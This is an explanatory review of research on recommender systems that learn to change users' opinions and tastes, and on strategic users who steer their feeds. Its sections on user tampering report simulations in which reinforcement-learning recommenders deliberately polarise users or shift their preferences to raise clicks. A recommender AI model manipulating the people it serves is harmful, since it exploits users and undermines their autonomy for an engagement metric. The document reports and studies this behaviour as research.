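# Strategic users who anticipate and counteract the influence of recommender systems

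## Why a recommender might manipulate its users, and what that result assumes

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees next on an online platform. It bases these choices on what that person and millions of others have clicked, watched, skipped or bought. Some people, whom researchers call strategic users, know this and skip a video they would have enjoyed, or like a post they barely read, to influence what the recommender shows them later.

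Several formal papers conclude that a recommender built to maximise engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time and other measurable reactions) over a long period can gain by changing its users' tastes or opinions. These papers mostly assume that users respond to each item without considering what the system will learn from a click. Strategic users do consider this, which complicates the conclusion.

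### How a recommender learns from clicks

Few people rate what they see, so most platforms learn from behaviour instead. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the usual design in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. The system uses logged behaviour to learn a score for each pair of user and item, which estimates how likely the user is to click, buy or keep watching in the current context. It then orders the candidate items in the feed from highest score to lowest.

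Matrix factorisation, a classic way to compute the score, gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries. The numbers have no labels, but one may end up tracking something like where a film falls between comedy and drama. Large platforms now use neural networks to produce the lists, but users' lists are still close to those of the items they are likely to choose. When a user watches a horror film to the end, the next update moves their list a little closer to those of horror films, and more horror films appear in their feed.

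Platforms count different things as reactions. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok starts by drawing inferences about a new user from signals such as how long they stay on a video, whereas older networks started by asking whom they wanted to follow. X published its ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, including a reply, a click, time spent reading, a mute and a report, and combines these probabilities into one weighted score.

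A click therefore has two effects. It opens the article, and it changes the data behind the next recommendation.

### The next click and the long run

The simplest recommender shows users whatever they are most likely to react to immediately. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares this to settling for a local optimum in the space of a user's interests, and contrasts it with choosing a whole sequence of recommendations for their combined reward.

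A recommender can be designed to account for longer-term effects in two ways. One is to judge each recommendation by a slower outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes a Spotify system that ranks podcasts by how much listeners engage over the 60 days after a recommendation. The system uses the first days of listening to predict the rest, so it doesn't have to wait two months to learn. Spotify now runs this method in production, but it treats each recommendation separately. The other way is to plan, taking into account that today's recommendation may change how the same person responds to tomorrow's, and the manipulation results concern recommenders that plan in this way.

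Planning recommenders generally use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, which for a recommender is a summary of the user's recent behaviour. It takes an action (showing an item), collects a reward, such as one point for a click, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

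In that total, later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0, only the next click counts, and engineers call such a recommender myopic. At 0.99, a click a hundred steps away still counts more than a third as much as a click now. The effective horizon, 1 divided by (1 minus the discount factor), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 1 for a discount factor of 0, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

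It is hard to tell how many real recommenders plan in this sense. The best-known paper on manipulation, from 2023, cited Facebook's reinforcement learning tools as a sign that the method was coming into use. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues still called reinforcement learning recommenders largely experimental and not widely deployed. Yet *SaFRO* (2026) describes live tests of a satisfaction-trained ranking method in search on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. Its offline comparisons include reinforcement learning methods built to bring users back the next day. Long-run objectives are clearly in commercial use, but full planning over a user's future states may be much rarer.

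### User tampering

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender that plans ahead might learn to change people's interests and beliefs as well as serve them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) defined this behavior and demonstrated it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

Kasirzadeh and Evans began with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what a system decides, what it is rewarded for and which variables affect which. In the simplest version, the state and the recommendation together produce the next state, and the change of state produces the reward. They argue that the diagram also needs a variable for the user's hidden opinions and interests, because these affect what happens next but aren't in the recommender's records. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics,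 Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

The new variable brings two arrows with it. Hidden opinions affect the next recorded behaviour, and what people read can affect their later opinions. Put together, the arrows form a path that runs

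recommendation → hidden opinions → later behaviour → reward.

In the theory of these diagrams, a system has a control incentive over any variable that lies on such a path from a decision to a reward, because the decision can affect the reward by changing that variable. The incentive becomes an instrumental goal if some particular change in the variable would also raise the expected reward. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's first definition, user tampering is learnable when the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some point in time. Nobody has to program this goal in. A recommender that keeps whatever behavior raises its total clicks can learn to influence opinions along with harmless ways of getting clicks.

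The second definition covers whether a recommender has learned user tampering, not only whether it could. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what the policy produced by the same training would recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why remedies for reward tampering do not work for recommenders. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the parameters used to compute its rewards. A recommender's reward function stays fixed, since a click is always worth one point, and the system instead tampers with part of its environment, the person who clicks. Several fixes for reward tampering require that the hidden variable leave no trace in the next state, but a recommender learns from that trace. Another proposal would reward the system according to a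 separate model of what the user likes instead of the user's actual clicks. That removes the incentive to manipulate the user, but someone who became interested in politics on their own would still get almost no political articles until somebody worked out how to update the model without letting the recommender's influence back in.

### A simulation with political content

The diagram shows that a recommender could manipulate its users. To find out whether a standard algorithm would do so, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns the recommender one point. Each user has three click probabilities, one for each source. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist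 and 10% of right-wing items, and two right-wing users mirror these. A centrist clicks on 40% of centrist items and 20% of the rest. The recommender isn't given these probabilities, only counts of what it has shown from each source and how many clicks followed.

Users change by a single rule. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, whether or not they click on it, their probability of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting probability capped at 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users who receive left-wing items. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing a lot of the other side's content on social media can make people more partisan, and they are open about how much they simplified it.

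A hypothetical example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose one right-wing item raises the strong left user's click rate on left-wing items by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks by showing it, because this user would have clicked on a left-wing item with probability 0.4 and clicks on this one with probability 0.1. Every later left-wing item then gains an extra 0.04 expected clicks, so eight of them make up for the loss. A myopic recommender ignores those later gains and never shows the right-wing item. In an endless session, showing it becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.88, an effective horizon of eight or nine steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans set the discount factor at 0.999, so the thirtieth click was worth 97% of the first.

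The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every trial. The experiment used the plain version instead of the deep-learning version that industry would use because the plain one provably converges to the best policy. A deep network might have settled on a harmless strategy by luck.

The recommender learned a three-phase policy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing items, which allowed it to identify the user. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, which these users seldom click on. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing items, which the users were now far more likely to click on. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule leaves unchanged, got centrist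 items. The same pattern appeared after retraining and in tests on four kinds of user that had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The baseline collected about as many clicks. They take this as an added reason for concern, since the algorithm kept converging on the manipulative policy although a less manipulative one got nearly as many clicks. But the baseline also polarises people, by accident, because its ten random recommendations include three or four from the opposing side. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much tampering increases clicks. It is much clearer that the learned policy does tamper, in the sense of the second definition, because if opinions were fixed there would be no reason to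 show right-wing items to a user already known to be on the left.

Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), built on an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's tampering paper. Sparr gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to push political opinions in a chosen direction. This is a different danger because someone has to intend the manipulation, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender was rewarded only for clicks.

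### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

The argument also applies outside politics. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who have them react more strongly. A recommender with a long horizon therefore has a reason to move users towards those tastes.

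Their simulated users are more elaborate. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer the two are. The recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one and is more likely to pick a better match. How reliably users pick good matches depends on where their tastes are on the circle. Most users start near 130 degrees. Reliability has a weak peak nearby, at 80 degrees, and a much stronger one on the far side, at 270 degrees.

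The user's tastes also change, following a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The user expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the present one, and tends to adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy. In this choice, present tastes have a weight of 0.9 and prospective new ones 0.1.

Carroll and colleagues trained three recommenders. The first had a discount factor of 0 and the second had one of 0.99. The third also had a long horizon, but was penalised for choosing items that didn't suit the user's original tastes or the tastes the same user would have developed under a recommender that picks at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. The table gives total engagement per simulated user, judged by each set of tastes.

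| Tastes used to judge the chosen items | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender raised engagement by almost a third over the myopic one by moving users to the far side of the circle, where they chose things they would not have liked before. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users close to where they started. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which seems generous for a drop of about 30%. They also say that they built the environment so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings might not have this property.

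Both papers are demonstrations in environments built for the purpose. Two years later, some of the same researchers made a more general argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). They consider a user with two possible sets of preferences, who can change from the first to the second but not back. If a recommender can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. In their example, a user hates being shown conspiracy theories (−100) until the first exposure makes him a believer, after which he values each one at +100, so the total reward becomes positive at the third step.

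The theorem does not show that short horizons are safe. In the same paper, a myopic recommender serves clickbait because the click is immediate, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because disappointed users respond less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

Later papers treat influence as a goal or as something to limit. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies a recommender whose stated purpose is to shape a population's preferences, while *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline. Simulated users have also changed, and in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) they are language models. Recommendation increased polarisation in all four versions tested, but the increase was smaller when users saw the same number of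 posts with and without it, so some of the effect may come from the quantity of content.

### A user who cannot answer back

De Pasquale and colleagues write the standard user model as two equations, which give the user's next internal state and the user's reaction as functions of the present state and the latest recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users fit this model, with randomness added. Neither function takes the recommender's policy as an input. A right-wing article shifts a left-wing user by the same rule whether it was picked in the baseline's random phase or by Q-learning to increase reward 20 steps later. Since the shift happens with or without a click, this user cannot prevent it.

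The users in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper come closer to thinking ahead, because they form expectations about future feeds and adapt their tastes accordingly. But they base those expectations only on the mix of items now on offer, and don't consider that choosing differently might change their feed.

Researchers have begun to explicitly question the assumption that users are passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that in one earlier model people click on anything they are shown. In the paper's own model, users adjust how much they engage, which can limit the drift in their opinions.

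Once users' reactions depend on what the recommender will do with them, there are two decision-makers, so the situation is a game and no longer fits a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker. The usual way to predict the outcome of a game is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as it can. A platform that fixes its algorithm and leaves users to adapt is a natural leader, and it has to choose its policy with their response in mind. The recommender in the tampering simulation didn't have to anticipate such a response. It lost a few clicks in the second quarter of the session when it polarised a user, and no user could make that loss larger.

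## What makes a user strategic

In the tampering simulation, users click without considering what the recommender will learn from their clicks. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a user who does consider this and a "naive" user who doesn't.

### The naive policy and the strategic policy

In the model, a user and a platform interact T times. At step t, the platform recommends an item Z_t, the user responds with a behaviour B_t, and the user gets a payoff U(Z_t, B_t). A behaviour can combine several actions, such as listening to a song for 50 seconds and then pressing "like". Two different behaviours can have the same payoff. For example, pressing "like" instead of "dislike" after those 50 seconds may not change how much the user enjoyed the song, but it can change what plays next.

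The naive policy responds to each item with whatever has the highest immediate payoff:

choose B_t to maximise U(Z_t, B_t).

The strategic policy is the rule for responding to items that maximises the expected value of

U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

where each new item depends, through the recommendation algorithm, on how the user responded to earlier ones. When T = 1, the sum has only one term and the two policies are the same.

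Cen and colleagues give the example of a cat video on Instagram, to which one can add hypothetical numbers. Suppose the video is worth 2 points to a user who watches it and 0 to one who skips it. The user believes that watching will fill the rest of the session with cat videos, also worth 2 each, and that skipping will bring other videos worth 3 each. In a session of T videos, including the first, watching gives 2T points and skipping gives 3(T − 1). The user should therefore watch if the session has one or two videos and skip if it has four or more. At three, the options tie.

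The user makes this calculation using the algorithm they believe the platform runs, which may not be the real one. If a single view hardly affects the platform's recommendations, the user in the example gives up 2 points for nothing but is still strategic. Beliefs also determine how a strategic user behaves. A user who thinks Instagram tracks viewing time will stop the cat video early, while one who thinks it tracks only likes and comments may watch to the end without liking or commenting. The naive policy doesn't depend on these beliefs or on T, and Cen and colleagues built an experiment on this difference between naive and strategic users.

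In the earlier paper *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) assumed that users know the platform's algorithm exactly and care about their payoff in the long-run limit, with no discounting. They chose the limit because they think people consider how a platform uses their data without much regard for when the consequences will arrive. This assumption affects which remedies could work. If a platform waited a month before learning from a click, users who discount the future might worry less about the effect, but users who care only about the long run would behave exactly as before.

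### Three separate abilities

A strategic user foresees that the recommender will learn from their clicks. To resist a manipulative recommender, the user may also need to foresee that content will change their tastes, and to stick to a plan when a tempting item appears. A person can have any of these abilities without the others.

Besides planning ahead, a user needs some idea of how the recommender works to foresee that it will use their clicks as data. A viewer who sits through a slow first episode because the series improves is planning ahead, but would do the same when watching on DVD. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) separates this kind of planning from using a "mental model" of the recommender to influence what it shows, and predicts that most users will pick the option they like best at the moment. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews with 34 active users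 of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, which suggest that mental models are common, at least among such users. Interviewees frequently clicked on posts to get more of the same, or skipped quickly past posts they disliked to shape their feed. The paper calls this "intentional implicit feedback" and distinguishes it from the signals people give off without meaning to.

Users find it harder to foresee changes in their own tastes than to predict what a recommender will show them. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalisation when preferences change, draws on research into projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Someone with this bias may know how to get more true-crime videos but not foresee how a month of watching them will affect their interest in other subjects.

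Models of strategic users often assume that users can stick to a plan. In Cen and colleagues' model, a strategic user chooses a policy before seeing the first item and never departs from it. In *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), users also decide in advance how much of each type of content to consume while the recommender learns their preferences. Users have less control in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025). They decide deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay.

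| Model | Does the user foresee that a click is data? | Tastes | Can the user stick to a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Fixed | Yes |
| Haupt and colleagues | Yes | Fixed | Yes |
| Shirali | Yes | Fixed within a session | Partly, since impulse sets viewing time |
| *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* | No | Change with clicks and with other people's opinions | Yes, a fixed rule for clicking less |
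| Kasirzadeh and Evans | No | Change with what the recommender shows | They have no plan |

These models cover users who think about the recommender and users whose tastes it can change, but none has users who fit both descriptions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* compares a larger set of papers with the same gap. Three of them model strategic users and others model opinion drift, but none models both. The paper's own model is a partial exception, because its users want to keep their original opinions. But they follow a fixed rule, dividing their probability of clicking by a constant whenever their opinion is more than a set distance from where it started. They respond to drift that has already happened and ignore what the recommender will learn from their clicks.

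A rule for taste change would not be enough to fill this gap, because the strategic policy adds up payoffs from a single function U, and a person whose tastes change has more than one set of payoffs. If the user in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' conspiracy-theory example could look ahead and judged each payoff by the tastes they would have at the time, they would accept the first conspiracy theory in any but the shortest session, which the recommender's objective also favors. They would refuse it if they judged the whole sequence by their present tastes. Foresight therefore leads this user to resist only if they also give their present tastes priority over their future ones.

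### Behaviour that resembles steering

Steering means changing one's clicks or viewing to change later recommendations. One way to recognise it is to consider how the user would behave if the recommender stopped learning. A user who had been steering would no longer have a reason to, and would go back to responding to each item for its own sake. The distortion is the difference between what this user consumes now and what they would consume then.

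Weak self-control does not make a user strategic. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will move the bowl. A host who takes the eating as a request for more will refill the bowl and make the problem worse. The guest misleads the host, as a strategic user may mislead a platform, but is not trying to influence anyone and would eat just as much if nobody were watching.

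People whose tastes have really changed would also behave the same way with the learning switched off, as would people whose tastes vary with the situation. *Tasteply* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences from situational ones that turn on and off with context. In an example from Shirali, a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting wants calm music while working and the singer while relaxing later. If they skip the singer's songs in the morning and play them all evening, their listening record may look like an attempt to manage the feed, but they chose what they wanted each time.

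People who hide their interests for privacy also change their behaviour because of what a system learns, so the test cannot distinguish them from people who steer, but their aim is different. Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016), in *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, consider users who want to be able to deny an interest in a sensitive topic, such as bankruptcy or cancer. Their measure is the probability that a search engine would assign to the interest after seeing the user's actions, divided by the probability before. These users want a ratio close to 1, which means that the engine has learned almost nothing. A user steering towards jazz wants the ratio for jazz to be as high as possible.

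Privacy tools therefore add noise. TrackMeNot sends extra queries, and GooPIR adds masking keywords to real queries and then filters the results. In Mac Aonghusa and Leith's tests on Google Search, three to five revealing queries were enough to infer that a user was more likely than not to be interested in a topic, for every sensitive topic tested. Random queries and misleading clicks offered little or no protection over the longer term, but a consistent false interest, created with queries about an uninteresting "proxy" topic, protected users on every topic.

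### Strategic classification

A related field, strategic classification, studies people who alter what a decision-maker sees in order to win a favourable decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each applicant +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The Contestant has features x, can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and receives

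f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant makes the change needed to be accepted if it costs less than 2. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict success, so parents buy an attic full of unread books.

Applicants for a loan or a job all want the Jury to accept them, but listeners differ in which songs they want recommended. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, therefore distinguish predictions about people, as in lending and hiring, from predictions made for people, as in recommendation. In recommendation, users want correct predictions, which is also the system's goal, and the system benefits from telling them clearly how it works. This describes a recommender designed to satisfy its users well, but it fits less well when the recommender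 maximises engagement, which may fall if users know how to steer away from whatever holds their attention longest.

Timing also differs, because the applicant faces a single decision while a recommender's user responds repeatedly. Each response is both consumption and training data, so steering the recommender usually makes the consumption itself worse. A listener who skips a good song misses the song, whereas parents spend money on books they don't read. Cen and colleagues add in their 2023 paper that applicants in strategic classification start from true features and alter them slightly, whereas the users they study have no true behaviour to depart from, since their response to an item may always depend on the algorithm that recommended it.

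### Hard cases

The formal definition only partly captures a seemingly clear example of steering, in which a listener skips a song they love to avoid getting fifty like it. Because U assigns a payoff to each item separately, the fiftieth similar song is worth as much as the first, so skipping makes sense only if the listener expects the alternatives to be better songs. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a preference for variety and suggest letting the payoff depend on the whole sequence.

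A user may like a dull video for several reasons. Cen and colleagues describe a TikTok user who does it to steer their feed, because they are fond of the video's creator and believe that TikTok will then show them more of that creator's work. If the user only wants to thank the creator, the like has an immediate payoff, so a naive user would give it too. The user may also want the video to reach more people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) points out that earlier models of strategic users leave this motive out, because they ignore how one person's clicks affect what others see. The strategic policy can account for this motive only if U depends on other people's feeds.

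A user can be strategic without distorting what they watch, for example by using a private window. They watch what a naive user would, for just as long, but keep it out of their history. They get the same benefit from the video either way, so even a slight concern about later recommendations is enough reason to use the private window. One participant in Cen and colleagues' survey avoided embarrassing searches outside incognito mode because they expected related adverts afterwards. This is steering if the participant disliked the adverts themselves, and hiding if they worried that someone else would see them. They may also have been wrong to think incognito mode prevents such adverts, since Mac Aonghusa and Leith warned that private browsing may not prevent personalisation.

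Other participants kept separate accounts for separate moods. Opening a second account is strategic because it makes sense only if each account's history shapes its own feed. After that, the user can behave naively on both and doesn't have to skip songs they like. Each account's history reflects steadier tastes. *Tasteply* presents a prototype that does something similar within one feed, showing a person's situational preferences as points on a map that they can move between. It has been tested with only five people.

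Deleting the app ends the recommendations, so it counts as steering only if the user means to come back to a fresh feed. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. In their model, a person decides deliberately whether to open the app, knowing that they will make some decisions on impulse once they are there. If they expect to regret the visit, they stay away, even though they would scroll for an hour if they went. To do this, they have to predict their own behavior, but they don't need to understand the recommender. Others may leave because of how the feed is changing their opinions. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a user whose opinion the recommendations keep pulling too far clicks less and less, and eventually stops.

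## Evidence that people steer their recommendations

A platform's logs show that a listener skipped a song, but not whether they disliked it or wanted to avoid being recommended similar songs. To separate these motives, Cen and colleagues changed what participants in an experiment believed about a recommender without changing its recommendations. Naive users would not react to such a change, so a difference in behaviour would suggest that some participants are strategic.

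### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues built a simple music player and recruited 750 people from an online research panel. They excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657. Of these, 45% were 35 or younger, and 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main outcomes before the analysis.

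Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, drawn from the top-song lists of 16 genres. Participants' actions did not affect what played next, so differences between groups had to come from what they had read. On a real platform, the differences could also come from the songs, because someone who presses "like" more often soon hears different ones, which may then change how they behave.

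At the start, half of the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm. The algorithm would learn their tastes from their behaviour, and at the end they would give feedback on the songs it recommended. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population likes. In Cen and colleagues' model, the promise of recommendations lengthens the horizon T, because current behaviour has later consequences.

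All participants then had a warm-up session, in which they used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, Cen and colleagues randomly split them into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The third group got no information about how the algorithm learned. With the two descriptions of the study, the three messages made six combinations.

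### What changed

The table shows the effects on behaviour in the second session, with standard errors in brackets. It compares the two messages with no message, and the promise of recommendations with no promise.

| Behaviour | Message that likes count | Message that listening time counts | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
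| Skips in a song's first five seconds | No significant effect | No significant effect | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Clicks on "back", "pause" and the song timeline | No significant effect | No significant effect | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average listening time per song (log scale) | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.2 (0.1) |
| Variation in listening time between songs (log scale) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 (0.1) |

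Participants who read that likes counted gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, against 6.4 for those who read that listening time counted. The message about listening time didn't mention likes. Its readers apparently assumed that music services normally use likes, and pressed the buttons less once they thought something else mattered more. The share of people who pressed "like" or "dislike" at most once was 15% with no message, 4% with the message about likes and 23% with the message about listening time.

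The results for listening time are weaker. A strategic user who thinks that listening time counts should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would increase the variation between songs without necessarily changing the average. The data point in this direction, but after a correction for testing several outcomes at once, the effect falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. Listening matters more here than button presses, which take almost no effort, because distortion is a change in what people consume. The two messages had at most a small effect on consumption.

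Expecting recommendations changed how people listened. Among people who expected them, 63% averaged less than 30 seconds per song, compared with 54% of the others. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants were training the algorithm, going through songs quickly to give it more feedback instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed. This is the experiment's closest evidence that people give up something now for better recommendations later. But the researchers didn't measure enjoyment, and a listener may lose little by cutting short a random song.

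Faster skipping also accounts for some of the extra likes, since people who hear more songs have more chances to like one. When Cen and colleagues analysed likes and dislikes per song heard, the effect of the promise was no longer significant at the 5% level, with or without an adjustment for behaviour in the warm-up. The effects of the two messages remained large. The promise therefore seems to have had a clearer effect on how fast people went through songs than on how readily they rated each one.

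The promise of recommendations also had the most effect on people who were already active. With the promise, 17% of participants gave more than 20 likes and dislikes, compared with 6% without it. In both groups, about one participant in seven pressed "like" at most once, so the promise did not persuade people who ignored the button to start using it.

### Steering or helping the researchers

Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, a problem known as experimenter demand. Someone who reads that an algorithm uses likes may press "like" just to help the researchers.

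Cen and colleagues argue that a desire to please the researchers cannot explain their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they could not easily guess that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that none of the instructions mentioned, and it affected even participants who were told nothing about how the algorithm learned. The message about listening time reduced likes, though participants had no obvious reason to think this would please the researchers.

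Two of their other arguments are less convincing. They say the message about likes significantly changed the variation in listening time, but their results give p = 0.06. They also point out that older and younger people responded differently to the promise, which they consider unlikely if participants were only trying to please. But the two groups could have different ideas of what a researcher wants.

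A more serious problem is that the messages worked about as well on people who expected no recommendations. In the model, strategic users care what the algorithm measures only because they will receive its recommendations, so the messages should have mainly affected participants who expected them. Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between the messages and this expectation for any outcome, which they call surprising. The standard errors leave room for a moderate difference between the two groups, but for likes and dislikes they rule out an effect only on people who expected recommendations.

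Cen and colleagues suggest that people who steer on Spotify may keep doing so out of habit in an experiment where it gains them nothing. They also think that participants who expected recommendations believed likes matter more than listening time, and so pressed "like" more often whichever message they had read. But cooperation would produce the same pattern, because a participant who wants the researchers to learn what people like will use whichever signal the algorithm is said to read and drop the other. So the effects of the messages are good evidence that people adapt their signals to what they think an algorithm measures, but weaker evidence that they do so to improve their own future recommendations. The evidence for that motive comes mainly from the effect of promising participants recommendations.

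### Who responded to the promise

If people respond to the promise because they want better recommendations, those who care most about recommendations should respond most. Cen and colleagues tested this by comparing frequent and infrequent users of music services. They also compared age groups, expecting younger people to be more strategic. They had planned to look at people under 25 and at TikTok users, but only 72 participants were under 25, and they mistakenly left the TikTok question out of the final survey. The table gives the effect of the promise in each group, with standard errors.

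| Group | Likes and dislikes | Skips in the first five seconds | Clicks on other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of music services | +4.7 (0.9) | +4.2 (1.3) | +9.8 (3.3) |
| Infrequent users | +1.5 (1.1) | +0.9 (1.5) | +0.1 (4.4) |
| Younger participants (split at 35) | +2.7 (1.1) | +5.6 (1.6) | +2.7 (4.3) |
| Older participants | +4.4 (1.0) | +1.3 (1.3) | +12.6 (3.6) |

Frequent users, who listened through such services more than once a week, responded more on all three measures. The difference is statistically significant only for likes and dislikes (p = 0.03), partly because the experiment had just 200 infrequent users. The pattern still supports the idea that people were acting for their own benefit, since a wish to please the researchers has no obvious connection with how often someone uses Spotify. But frequent users are also more practised with the buttons, which could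 explain some of the difference.

Younger people were not more strategic overall. They skipped more, while older people pressed more buttons, but only the difference in skips was significant (p = 0.03). Both age groups adjusted their likes and dislikes in response to the messages, as did both frequent and infrequent users.

After the sessions, 53% of participants said they had definitely or probably changed how they interacted with songs. This answer was 23 percentage points more common among people who had read that likes counted, and 16 points more common among those who had read that listening time counted, than among people who had read neither. Even among participants who said they hadn't changed anything, the message about likes raised the number of likes and dislikes by 2.1 (standard error 1.0), and the message about listening time lowered it by 3.4 (1.1). Some people may adapt to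 an algorithm without noticing, in which case surveys will miss them.

Cen and colleagues' experiment first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and Jennifer Allen, a coauthor, presented it at Yale in October 2025. The abstract of her talk gives the effect of the promise as "6.9 times more" explicit feedback. In the preprint, the figure is 6.9 additional clicks on the player's other controls, which is a much smaller effect, and the preprint's figures are the ones to rely on.

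### What people say they do on real platforms

The experiment can't show how many people steer, because it measures only averages. If one person reacts to a message by liking more songs and another by liking fewer, the two changes cancel out. Surveys and interviews can at least count the people who say they steer.

Cen and colleagues asked their participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions, counting someone as strategic only if the answer showed that they anticipated an effect on later recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it. On average, 47% of the answers met this standard, 28% did not and 25% were unclear. These shares are rough, and the first has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar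 ones, which may have prompted some people to agree.

In the answers, one participant described giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Others left a playlist in one genre running for a day or two to change their recommendations, or searched for a product on Google so that adverts for it would appear. A YouTube user liked videos they disliked, disliked ones they enjoyed and sometimes left the room while a video was playing. They hoped this would keep the recommendations varied, and used their subscriptions to find what they wanted to watch.

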